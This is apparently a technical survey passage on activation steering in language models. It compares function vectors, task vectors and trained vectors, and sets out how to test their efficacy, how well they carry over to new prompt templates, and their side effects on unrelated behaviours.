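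A common variant averages the arrow's hidden state over many prompts, as *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes. Todd and colleagues added such an average to the hidden state of a new prompt. In GPT-J, this reached 24.3% accuracy on antonyms at layer 12, but averaged only 9.5% over six tasks in their main comparison. Accuracy was probably low because the average also contains everything else the prompts have in common, much of which is already in the new prompt's state.

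Subtracting the average state from prompts without examples, as Nadaf does, should remove much of this shared material. If $h$ is the state on the new prompt, adding the mean difference at strength 1 gives

$$h + (\bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}) = \bar h_{\text{with}} + (h - \bar h_{\text{without}})$$

This is the typical state with examples, plus whatever is particular to the current word. The method needs no search over heads and, unlike replacement, keeps information about the current prompt. But it captures not only the task but every other systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, including their length.

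Averaging also hides what each example contributes. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead summed the selected heads' outputs on a single prompt. To isolate one example's contribution, they blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples. In Gemma 2 2B, a weighted sum of these contributions pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Injecting the weighted sum recovered most of the full vector's effect.

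The weights depend on how informative the examples are. An example such as "cut → cut" is ambiguous because it fits both forming the past tense and plain copying. When prompts included ambiguous examples, the heads attended more to the clear ones. In one ten-example test, the three clear examples received 32% of the attention to examples when the model processed each example in isolation, and 61% when it could compare them. A per-prompt vector is therefore useful for checking where a task representation came from, but it keeps the quirks of its prompt, which averaging would remove.

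Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, skip extraction altogether. They add a vector $\theta$ to the hidden state and adjust its numbers by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is a question without examples and $y$ is the right answer. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, trained vectors averaged 83.5% over seven tasks, compared with 37.8% for task vectors and 37.3% for function vectors. The model itself scored just under 80% with eight examples in its prompt. A middle layer may not suit the extracted vectors best, but the trained ones did better at every layer. They also reached 78.4% when added at the fourth token of the prompt, where the extracted vectors scored below 3%.

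When prompts already contained eight examples, extracted vectors could lower accuracy below the level reached with the examples alone. Adding a function vector reduced it to 74.8%, and injecting a task vector reduced it to 56.1%.

The main objection to training is that it can find a vector that produces the right answers even if the model would not form a similar one itself. Trained vectors for two tasks with the answers "true" and "false" pointed in similar directions, and those trained for late layers translated directly into task-related words. These results suggest that trained vectors may work partly by making certain answers more likely. This is acceptable if the goal is to control the model, but it makes trained vectors weaker evidence of how the model represents tasks.

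### From a few models to 36

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors on prompts without examples. Averaged over six tasks, adding the vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. They counted only questions that the model could answer with ten examples in the prompt, so 100% would mean that the vector fully replaced the examples. On 34 other tasks, the two models reached 46.1% and 74.2%. These prompts had the same format as the prompts used to extract the vectors, and new templates are a harder test.

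*Steering off Course* tried function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation to and from English for four other languages. The table shows the share of model-task pairings in which the vector alone recovered a given fraction of five-example accuracy.

| Method | Half of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | All of it |
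|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default settings were a strength of 1 and few heads. Tuning covered eight strengths from 0.5 to 64 and eight head counts from 2 to 1,024. All three rows use the best layer for each pairing. Even the 52% is optimistic, because the tuned row also uses the best strength and head count.

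These results contradict the earlier ones less than it may seem. GPT-J's average of 57.5% would pass the 50% mark but not the 75% mark, and Llama 2 70B's 83.8% would miss the 90% mark. The comparison is rough because Todd and colleagues measured against ten examples. The larger test also shows how much the results vary. Function vectors for translating out of English did poorly in many models, while task vectors worked fairly well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Extra training after the main run, such as training to follow instructions, tended to improve results with function vectors and worsen them with task vectors.

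### Why a vector falls short

One reason is that a task can depend on many heads. In Mistral 7B, a function vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English also generally needed 64 or more. The ranking method may make this worse because, as Yang and colleagues point out, testing heads one at a time ignores how they work together. If two heads carry the same information, each may look unimportant alone.

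In-context learning doesn't require a compact task representation. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on tasks such as linear regression. Task vectors formed, but they were often weak, and in deeper models the task information seemed to spread over several layers. When the training format had an extra token between input and output, like the arrow in "big → small", they found no task vector. Adding a training objective produced a strong vector at a location chosen in advance, but this is only an option for someone who is training the model.

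The best layer also differs between models and tasks. Task vectors are especially sensitive to the choice of layer. In *Steering off Course*, they often did well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers. The study found no pattern in features such as the number of layers, the number of heads and the vocabulary size that explained which models resist steering, so settings that work in one model are a poor guide for another.

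Some tasks may be impossible for a single vector, whatever the settings. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* derives such a limit from its conjecture that a task vector works like one example. In a simplified transformer, a single example with input $\tilde x$ and output $\tilde y$ leads to the following answer for a new input $x$, up to a constant factor:

$$\hat y = Wx, \qquad W = \tilde y\,\tilde x^\top$$

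Because $\tilde x^\top x$ is just a number, every answer is a multiple of $\tilde y$. Now consider a task that runs in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter, where "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". This requires both $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Since all outputs lie along one line, $y$ must be a multiple of $x$, say $y = cx$. Then

$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$$

so $c$ is 1 or −1. A single vector of this kind can copy its input or reverse its sign, but it cannot carry out any other two-way mapping.

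LLaMA 7B behaved much as this predicts. With a task vector, it scored 91% on converting lowercase letters to uppercase and 99% on the reverse, but only 55% when it had to switch each letter to the other case. It usually produced the right letter, but often in the wrong case. With ten examples in the prompt, it scored 100%. Copying and antonyms were exceptions, at 98% and 73%, which the theory allows if opposites are roughly each other's negatives.

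The proof covers only the simplified model. Some two-way tasks are also hard even with examples. On translation in both directions between English and French, LLaMA 7B scored 54% with examples and 35% with a task vector. The letter-case result is more convincing because examples are enough to solve that task completely.

In the same paper, injecting a separate vector at every arrow in a prompt with examples beat a single vector by only one or two percentage points on two-way tasks in LLaMA 13B. The limit also affects scope. Switching case means treating some inputs one way and others the opposite way, so a user who wants an effect that depends on the input may not be able to get it from one task vector.

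### Why a random vector is a needed control

Injecting any large vector disturbs a model and might change its answers, so a rise in accuracy does not prove that the vector carries the task. To check whether the disturbance alone explains the rise, researchers can inject a random vector of the same length at the same place.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, extracted and injected representations of two rules for sequences of arbitrary words. Under the ABA rule, the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The test prompts gave Gemma 2 2B two words and no examples, so they didn't indicate which rule to follow. Wessel built a function vector for each rule from 29 of the model's 208 attention heads and added it at layer 12 with a strength of 25.

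| Intervention | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Function vector for the rule | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Random vector of equal length | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Function vector, with nine later heads switched off | 13.0% | 28.5% |

None of the gain comes from the length of the injected vector. The two function vectors also serve as controls for each other, since they produce different answers to the same kind of prompt. This comparison is arguably stricter than the one with a random vector, because a random direction in 2,304 dimensions is unlikely to match anything the model uses. The nine heads in the last row normally retrieve the word to be repeated. Without them, the function vector loses most of its effect, so it seems to supply the rule while other parts of the model carry it out.

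The experiment also shows that a vector can look useless at the default strength of 1 but work well at a higher one. On ABA, accuracy was 2% at strength 1, 55% at 10, 86% at 25 and 21.5% at 100. Raising the strength too far undoes most of the gain and can also make a model's writing less fluent.

Adding the random vector cut accuracy on ABB from the unaided model's 11% to 0.5%, even though the vector carried no task. The same control is therefore useful for measuring side effects. If a random vector changes unrelated answers as much as a function vector of equal length does, the changes are probably due to the vector's length rather than the task.

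## Testing whether the effect carries over to new prompts

Most of the accuracy figures in the previous section come from prompts in exactly the same format as those used to extract the vector, so they measure efficacy. Users word the same request in many ways, and a vector that works on "big →" may do nothing for "What is the opposite of big?". Generalization therefore has to be tested separately, and the results depend a good deal on how the test is designed. The results below are for task representations, except in the last part, which covers behaviour vectors.

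### Building the test

A template is the fixed wording around the word in question, such as "The opposite of … is". A thorough test uses several templates, both to make vectors and to try them out:

1. Write the templates, and set aside test words that appear in none of the example prompts.
2. Extract one vector from each template.
3. Choose the layer and strength on some of the test words, and keep the rest for the final scores.
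4. Inject every vector into prompts without examples in every template, and record the accuracy of each combination.
5. Run the same prompts with no vector, and again with examples, to see how much there was to gain.

Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy of the vector from template $i$ on prompts in template $j$. With $K$ templates, the usual summary compares two averages:

$$\text{matched} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i A_{ii} \qquad\qquad \text{crossed} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} A_{ij}$$

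The wording of the template a vector comes from can matter even when the gap between the matched and crossed averages is small. Suppose there are two templates, and the vector from one scores 90% on both while the vector from the other scores 10% on both. The matched and crossed averages are both 50%, so the gap is zero, yet the second vector is nearly useless. A generalization test should therefore report the spread of the scores, or at least the lowest one, along with the mean.

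*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) divides a behaviour vector's effect in a new setting by the effect of a vector made for that setting. Applied to accuracy, this ratio is $A_{ij}/A_{jj}$. In the invented example, it is 9 in one direction and 0.11 in the other, which makes the bad vector easy to spot.

### From 20 templates to 4,032 pairs

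Todd and colleagues tested their function vectors in GPT-J on 20 further templates, with different prefixes and different separators between question and answer. On prompts without examples, accuracy averaged 40.0% over six tasks, about 70% of the 57.5% reached with the original template. The unaided model averaged 6.2%. The standard deviation rose from 1.7 points with the original template to 16.7 with the new ones. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one in six would fall below 23%. Todd and colleagues call the performance similar to that with the original template, but this understates a drop of 17.5 points.

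Scores were higher on prompts with shuffled examples, at 76.2% with the new templates and 90.8% with the original. The researchers also tried the antonym vector on five ordinary sentence openings, including the synonym sentence mentioned earlier. GPT-J produced the antonym 46–68% of the time with the vector and less than 3% of the time without it. Scoring was more lenient here, since the antonym counted if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens.

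Nadaf ran a much larger test in 2026, using mean-difference vectors. Each of 12 tasks had eight templates in four styles: natural ("The opposite of big is"), symbolic ("antonym(big) ="), question and formal. Each task therefore had 56 ordered pairs of different templates, for a total of 4,032 across the 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results, in per cent, for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the lowest and highest matched scores among the eight templates.

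| Task | No vector | Matched | Crossed | Matched, by template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 46 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 10–92 |
| Plurals | 45 | 84.5 | 88.7 | 16–100 |
| Past tense | 50 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 62–100 |
| Capital cities | 8 | 66.5 | 63.2 | 22–88 |
| English to Spanish | 56 | 83.3 | 65.6 | 56–94 |
| Capital letters | 7 | 41.3 | 34.8 | 0–90 |

The crossed averages were close to the matched ones for most tasks. Translation lost the most, nearly 18 points, which left it only about 10 points above the unaided model. Across tasks that worked at all, the average loss was between 1.9 and 5.8 points, depending on the model. Vectors transferred equally well between and within styles.

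The last column shows that scores can vary widely between templates with nearly the same meaning. For antonyms, the template "… has the opposite meaning of" reached 10%, while "Given the word …, the antonym is" reached 92%. For capital letters, "… in uppercase is" scored 0% and "The uppercase version of … is" scored 90%. Templates that scored poorly on their own prompts also tended to produce vectors that did poorly on other templates' prompts, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Nadaf reasonably concludes that most failures to transfer come from weak source templates and not from a mismatch between templates. It therefore makes sense to try several templates before choosing a vector.

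Checking whether two templates give similar vectors can't replace running the grid. Once Nadaf accounted for which task a pair belonged to, the similarity of the two vectors explained at most an additional 1.1% of the variation in transfer.

Nadaf also reports that injection lowered a task's mean accuracy below the unaided model's in only 0–1% of cases, and that the average gain was 25 to 41 points, depending on the model. But these figures use the best score across all layers and at least eight strengths, so a vector counts as harmful only if it lowers accuracy at every setting tried, including the weakest. A user who has to fix the layer and strength in advance can't assume that harm will be as rare.

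The test is also easier than it looks because every template contains a word such as "antonym" or "capital". The prompt already names the task, so the vector only has to help the model carry it out. Some of the gain may also come from getting the model to answer in the right form. Llama named 84% of capitals with five examples in the prompt but only 8% without them, so it knew many capitals that it failed to give without examples. It may have started a longer phrase instead of giving the name, in which case the vector helps partly by making the model answer immediately.

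### When the vector carries the prompt's format

*Causality ≠ Invariance* varied the language and format of prompts as well as their wording. It built function vectors for seven tasks in four Llama and Qwen models, using open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and English multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for the same task, such as producing antonyms, were almost at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. They would have pointed in roughly the same direction if they represented only the task. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, whatever the task.

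The study then injected the vectors into prompts with two competing tasks. Each prompt listed three pairs of opposites, then two translations from English to French, then a new word. For "salty", the model without an injected vector gave 49% probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which continuations gained the most probability, in percentage points. It includes *concept vectors*, an alternative the study proposes.

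| Prompts used to make the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French fragments are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet, so the vector from French prompts did produce opposites, but in French. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French words almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did, so they seem to push models towards foreign languages in general. In the smaller models this push was negligible.

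Concept vectors are also sums of head outputs, but they use heads chosen because their outputs are similar when two prompts share a task, whatever the format. In all four models, none of the top five such heads was among the top five for function vectors. Concept vectors had more consistent effects across formats than function vectors, but their effects were smaller when the formats matched and very small on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a task already in the prompt, so they can't replace function vectors when the prompt gives no hint of the task.

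### Why both results can hold

Comparing the two tests resolves most of the apparent conflict between these findings and Nadaf's conclusion that the vectors capture an abstract instruction, independent of style.

Nadaf's templates are all in English and all call for a short answer. A vector that also favours English words and bare answers would score just as well on them, so the test can't detect those side effects. The vectors are also built differently. Nadaf's subtraction should remove some of the template's own wording, while *Causality ≠ Invariance* adds up head outputs without subtracting anything. Its test prompts also set two tasks against each other, with French as one of the options, so even a modest push towards French could easily show in the results.

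Vectors at right angles can also have similar effects on the task. When the same study copied single heads' outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts with shuffled examples, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 points on average. The shuffled examples already supplied the open-ended format, and the head's output supplied enough information about the task to help. When outputs were copied from open-ended English prompts into multiple-choice prompts, the best head raised the probability by only 2 points.

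The remaining disagreement is about how far to generalize. Nadaf's evidence supports independence from style across four styles of short English prompt, but *Causality ≠ Invariance* shows that this independence ends when the language or the form of the answer changes. Subtraction might still remove the push towards brackets and foreign words. Testing this would require making mean-difference vectors from French and multiple-choice prompts and injecting them into ordinary English prompts, which neither study did.

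Tests for side effects should include at least one template whose answers take a different form, and should record what kind of wrong answer the model gives. "Doux" is a correct opposite of "salty", but in the wrong language. On a plain accuracy measure it gets the same score as nonsense, although it indicates a different fault, which needs a different remedy.

### Where the vector comes from and how long it lasts

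Besides wording, the place in the prompt where a researcher takes and injects the vector matters, and so does the length of the answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied both with task vectors in Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The prompts alternated between questions marked "Q:" and answers marked "A:".

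The state at the colon just before the answer worked well as a task vector, and it worked better when more examples came before it. States from the other formatting tokens ("Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A") had almost no effect on most tasks when injected at the matching token of a new prompt. A simple classifier could still identify, almost without error, which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from the state at any of these tokens. Information about the task is therefore present throughout the prompt, but it takes a form that transfers to new prompts mainly where the model is about to produce an answer.

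Task vectors worked poorly on two of the 14 tasks, even at the last colon. Both tasks involved counting items of one kind in a list of three words. With 32 examples in the prompt, the models became much better at counting, but the task vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires tracking intermediate results, which a single state may not convey.

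The experiments also tested longer answers. After a single injection, the model correctly continued some tasks that repeated one operation or worked on a whole list. In others, the effect faded after the first item. It faded most when each item required a different task, such as an antonym followed by something else, and the vector then covered little more than the first task. Representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before each answer, but injecting those alone did not restore the full sequence either.

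In long outputs, the effect of a single injection may wear off too soon, but adding the vector again at every new token can carry the task too far, as happened with Todd and colleagues' French vector. Li and colleagues recommend renewing the vector at the boundaries between subtasks, which requires knowing where those boundaries are. Commas marked them clearly in their tasks, but they acknowledge that ordinary prose often lacks such clear boundaries.

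*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that replacing the state at one position transferred the task in 0% of cases, although a classifier could identify the task there every time. Replacing the states at several positions at once, about 30% of the way through the model's layers, transferred it in 96%. Success depended on whether token counts were compatible, which again suggests that the model represents the form of the answer as well. The 0% result doesn't hold generally, since Hendel and colleagues and Li and colleagues both got good results from a single position, but it suggests that a method that works on one set of prompts can fail completely on another.

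### How a good average can hide losses

All the scores so far are averages over many words. An average shows how many answers the model got right in total, but not whether they were the same ones as before. Take Llama's antonyms in Nadaf's test, which rose from 46% without a vector to about 74% with one. For 100 words, each of these invented cases fits both figures:

| Case | Right before | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right after |
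|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 28 | 0 | 74 |
| B | 46 | 43 | 15 | 74 |
| C | 46 | 54 | 26 | 74 |

The average gain is 28 points in all three cases. In case A, the vector ruins none of the answers that were right before. In case B, it ruins about a third of them. In case C, the most extreme, it fixes all 54 wrong answers but ruins 26 of the 46 right ones.

Nadaf accepts that the average effect can be positive even if many inputs go the wrong way. The researcher can check whether this happened without a new experiment, by counting changes word by word in the existing runs. Without that count, a report that injection was "almost never destructive" applies to whole tasks, not to single prompts.

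### Reversed effects in behaviour vectors

For behaviour vectors, researchers have made this kind of count. They use questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. For example, a question that tests for short-sightedness offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score, the logit. With $y^+$ for the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ for the other, the leaning on question $x$ and the effect of steering are

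$$m(x) = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-), \qquad \Delta m(x) = m_{\text{steered}}(x) - m(x)$$

A negative $\Delta m$ means that steering pushed the model away from the behaviour it was meant to strengthen. If three questions have effects of +3, +2 and −1, the mean is +1.3, even though steering had the opposite of the intended effect on one of them.

Tan and colleagues were the first to study this input by input, on 40 sets of questions and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They measured how steeply $m$ rises with the steering strength, rather than a single $\Delta m$. For several behaviours, the slope was negative on nearly half of the questions. In some sets, the questions split into two clusters, and steering moved $m$ in the intended direction for one cluster and in the opposite direction for the other.

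The effect varied partly because it often depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or whether it was "Yes" or "No", even though the data used to make the vectors was balanced between them. The favoured label differed from one behaviour to the next. A vector meant for a trait can therefore partly act as a vector for a letter, much as a function vector from multiple-choice prompts raises the probability of a bracket. In many sets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

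Tan and colleagues also tested transfer by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting tended to be easy to steer in the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but the effects were weaker on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

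In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which includes some previously published results, Braun (2025) repeated the count on 36 of these sets with Llama 2 7B. Steering moved about a third of all test questions the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

Better prompts did not solve the problem. Braun's seven types of prompt varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors had widely different directions (cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86), but their average effects were similar, and each type pushed between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer with every type, but which individual questions responded varied much more, and for some pairs of types the correlation across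 questions was negative. Switching to another type of prompt may therefore leave the average effect unchanged but alter which inputs go wrong.

One of Braun's measurements can partly predict how well a behaviour vector will steer. The vector is the mean of the differences in hidden states between the prompts in each contrasting pair. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals when these differences pointed in similar directions. When they didn't, they partly cancelled out, and no single direction suited most inputs. Nadaf compared finished vectors rather than the differences within one vector's data, and that comparison predicted almost nothing.

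We don't know how often task representations reverse, and we can't assume the figure of one third applies to them. When there are only two answers, any push away from one is a push towards the other, while an antonym prompt has thousands of possible continuations. A negative $\Delta m$ also doesn't always change the answer, because a model that strongly prefers one option can lose some of that preference and still choose it. Llama 2 is also from 2023, and newer models may behave differently. However, mean-difference vectors for tasks come from the same kind of averaging and subtraction, so examples that disagree could weaken them in the same way.

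## Testing what changes outside the task

All the tests so far use prompts on which somebody wants the vector to work. Most of what people type into a model falls outside that set, and one locality score can't summarise what happens there, because a vector can cause several kinds of trouble. For an antonym vector, four questions need separate tests:

| Question | A bad outcome | Prompts to use |
|---|---|---|
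| Do answers to unrelated prompts change? | "The capital of France is" gets "London" | Prompts that don't call for the task |
| Does the task continue after the model has given its answer? | The model gives "small", then reverses other words too | Prompts in scope, with long outputs |
| Does the vector override the user's own request? | A user asks for a synonym of "big" and gets "small" | Prompts that call for a different task |
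| Do other behaviours shift? | The answer is right, but the reply becomes curt | Open-ended questions, scored on many traits |

A vector can pass one of these tests and fail another. For steering aimed at safety, *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) similarly uses separate tests for whether the model keeps its unrelated abilities, still refuses harmful requests, and stays safe under adversarial prompts.

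Published evidence on task representations mainly covers continuation and overridden requests. A large study has examined shifts in other behaviours, but only for behaviour vectors.

### Capitals that nobody asked for

Some of Todd and colleagues' experiments indirectly measure side effects, though that was not their aim. They wrote sentence openings that name a country without asking for its capital and counted how often GPT-J mentioned the capital within the next ten tokens.

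| Opening | No vector | Capital-city function vector |
|---|---|---|
| "A couple of years ago I visited …, and" | 3.9% | 56.7% |
| "If you ever travel to …, you have to visit" | 23.2% | 70.4% |
| "When you think of …," | 7.4% | 72.4% |

The extra mentions are side effects for a user who wants capitals only on request. GPT-J originally continued the sentence about Grenada with the beauty of the island, but with the vector added, it placed the traveller in St. George's, the capital. Both continuations are fluent and plausible, so a test of writing quality would miss the change.

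These prompts all contain a country for the task to act on, so we can infer little from them about a prompt without one, such as "17 + 5 =". The vector might have no effect there, or it might disturb the answer simply because it is large, as Wessel's random vector did.

As with factual edits, counting changed answers misses any loss of confidence. A more sensitive measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without the vector, $p$, and with it, $p_v$:

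$$D(p \,\|\, p_v) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p_v(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. If the vector lowers the probability of "Paris" from 90% to 60%, and a single other token has the remaining probability both before and after, the divergence is about 0.23. *Causality ≠ Invariance* used this measure to compare the effects of vectors made from different prompt formats. Using it to compare a steered model with an unsteered one would detect changes too small to alter the answer.

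### When the task outlasts its answer

With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J completed "The word 'link' can be understood as a synonym for" with "lien", the French for "link", and then repeated the whole sentence in French. After translating "knight" in a sentence about looking up a word in a book, it started a new paragraph in French. With the Spanish vector, it switched languages in the middle of a sentence about a dictionary. In other examples it did not switch. For instance, when the word was "prohibited", the printed continuation ends after "interdit".

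Todd and colleagues take the translated sentences as a sign that the vector captured more than the one-word task in its examples. That may be right, but the translations have two other possible causes. The researchers added the vector again at every new token, so it kept steering the model towards French. And once the text contains a French word, a language model may continue in French even without the vector.

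Two further runs would help to separate these explanations. In the first, the researcher would stop injecting after the first translated word. In the second, the researcher would write "lien" into the prompt without injecting a vector. If GPT-J still carried on in French, no special property of the vector would be needed to explain the continuation. Li and colleagues found that the effect of a single injection often fades after one subtask, which suggests that repeated injection matters, though they used task vectors in newer models.

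Nobody knows how common the problem is, because Todd and colleagues say only that it happens "sometimes" and print selected examples. Their antonym outputs are too short to show whether the problem occurs there too. GPT-J wrote only five tokens for each, and in the printed examples it usually gave the antonym and then began a new paragraph.

### When the vector overrides the request

The prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" calls for a synonym. Todd and colleagues tested it in GPT-J with several function vectors, and with each one the model often performed the injected task instead.

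| Function vector | Output counted | No vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | The opposite | 2.4% | 52.7% |
| English to French | The French translation | 0.3% | 44.2% |
| Capital letters | The same word, capitalised | 5.5% | 81.5% |

The antonym vector made GPT-J give "correct" as a synonym for "erroneous" and "heal" as a synonym for "injure". Vectors for translation and capitalization also displaced the synonym, so confusion between closely related tasks can't alone explain the effect.

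The exact rates deserve some caution because the antonym figure has a standard deviation of 11 points across five runs. More importantly, Todd and colleagues did not report how often the model still gave a synonym, so the 47% of cases without an antonym could be mostly good synonyms or mostly nonsense. GPT-J was also not trained to follow instructions, so a modern assistant may not ignore half a sentence the way GPT-J did.

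The evidence on task vectors comes from Hendel and colleagues, who put examples of one task in the prompt and injected the vector for another task.

| Task in the prompt | Injected task | Accuracy on the prompt's task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

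Replacing the arrow's state removes the information it held about the prompt's task, but later attention heads could still have attended to the examples. The examples apparently had little influence. The results again omit how often the model kept to the original task.

Explicit instructions don't reliably prevent this kind of override, at least with steering directions for programming. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) steered three models towards one programming language or library while the prompt asked for the opposite one. The directions, which are closer to behaviour vectors than to task representations, could often compete with the instruction or override it. They worked best for widely used options such as Python and NumPy, and less well for rarer ones such as Seaborn and CuPy. Qwen2.5-Coder was the easiest model to override, but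 the effect was much stronger in some directions than in others.

A vector should sometimes override a user's request. Someone who adds a vector to keep a model polite, for example, presumably wants it to hold when a user asks for insults. The scope must therefore specify which requests the vector should override. A tester can then count replies that ignore a request they should have followed. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measure something close to this with a score they call instruction relevance. A language model judge gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for how clearly it addresses the original instruction. When they steered on non-English prompts, the intended effect often survived, but relevance and fluency suffered more.

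### What steering one behaviour does to 66 others

Ong and colleagues have done the most thorough study of how steering one behaviour with a vector shifts others. They covered 67 behaviours, from writing secure code to showing empathy. For each one, they made a vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at every token of the prompt and the reply. They used Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

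A change in behaviour can be detected only on prompts where that behaviour can appear, so the researchers used 96 prompts in six groups, including vague requests ("Book me a flight"), buggy code, upset users and borderline harmful questions. For each vector, they found the range of strengths that left the text coherent, then generated four replies to every prompt at each of five strengths in that range. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

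For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores. If $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope of behaviour $j$'s score on prompt $p$ as the strength of vector $i$ increases, the cross-effect is the average slope over $P$ prompts, and the total shift is that average times the width $w_i$ of the usable range:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \hat\beta_{ijp}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$$

The whole table took about 128,000 replies per model.

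Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant cross-effect, depending on the model, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant shift was 0.20–0.25 points. In the two larger models, a tenth of the significant shifts exceeded about three quarters of a point. Some of the largest were in Gemma 3 4B, where steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (volunteering suggestions the user hadn't asked for) by 1.09 points.

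Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control used only six measurements and one random seed, so it is weak support on its own. Two separate halves of the prompts also gave similar results, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, which is a better reason to trust the table.

The accuracy of the judge is less certain. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of a second model from another family, on the replies that both scored. But when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours, starting from ratings drafted by a language model, they agreed with the judge closely enough to meet the study's threshold on only four. The broad pattern is probably sound, but any single entry could partly reflect how language models understand a word such as "initiative".

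### One pattern behind most of the shifts

The side effects are far from independent. A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's table, which means that much of the table follows from two lists of numbers:

$$M_{ij} \approx a_i\, b_j$$

Here $a_i$ is how strongly vector $i$ makes the model elaborate, and $b_j$ is how much behaviour $j$ rises or falls when the model elaborates. Vectors that make the model elaborate more tend to increase examples, initiative and step-by-step teaching, and to reduce short answers and punchy copy. Vectors that make it elaborate less do the reverse. Someone who steers for one trait may therefore mostly notice a change in how much the model explains.

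The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues removed the part of each score that reply length predicts, so it does not arise simply because the judge gives longer replies higher scores. The 67 behaviours also do not all measure the same thing, since the strongest shared pattern explained only 9–10% of the variance in replies without steering.

For about half of the significant cross-effects, most of the shift was not due to the shared pattern. This was especially true of safety behaviours in the two Gemma models, so checking for changes in reply length is not a substitute for testing those behaviours directly.

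### Why similarity cannot predict the direction

A cheap way to anticipate side effects would be to compare the vectors themselves. If the vectors for thoroughness and for admitting uncertainty point in similar directions, steering towards one should presumably increase the other. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v_A, v_B) = \frac{v_A \cdot v_B}{\|v_A\|\,\|v_B\|}$$

Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves this number unchanged, but the real effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. Noise near zero alone doesn't explain these pairs, because on fresh statistical tests of both effects, all 39 held up in Gemma 3 4B, 89 of the 90 testable ones in Gemma 3 12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

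Any symmetric similarity score makes the same prediction for both directions, so it gets at least one of them wrong whenever the signs differ, however it is calculated. The shared pattern suggests one way such pairs could arise. A long, careful reply has more room for caveats, but a model steered towards caveats may write them in place of content.

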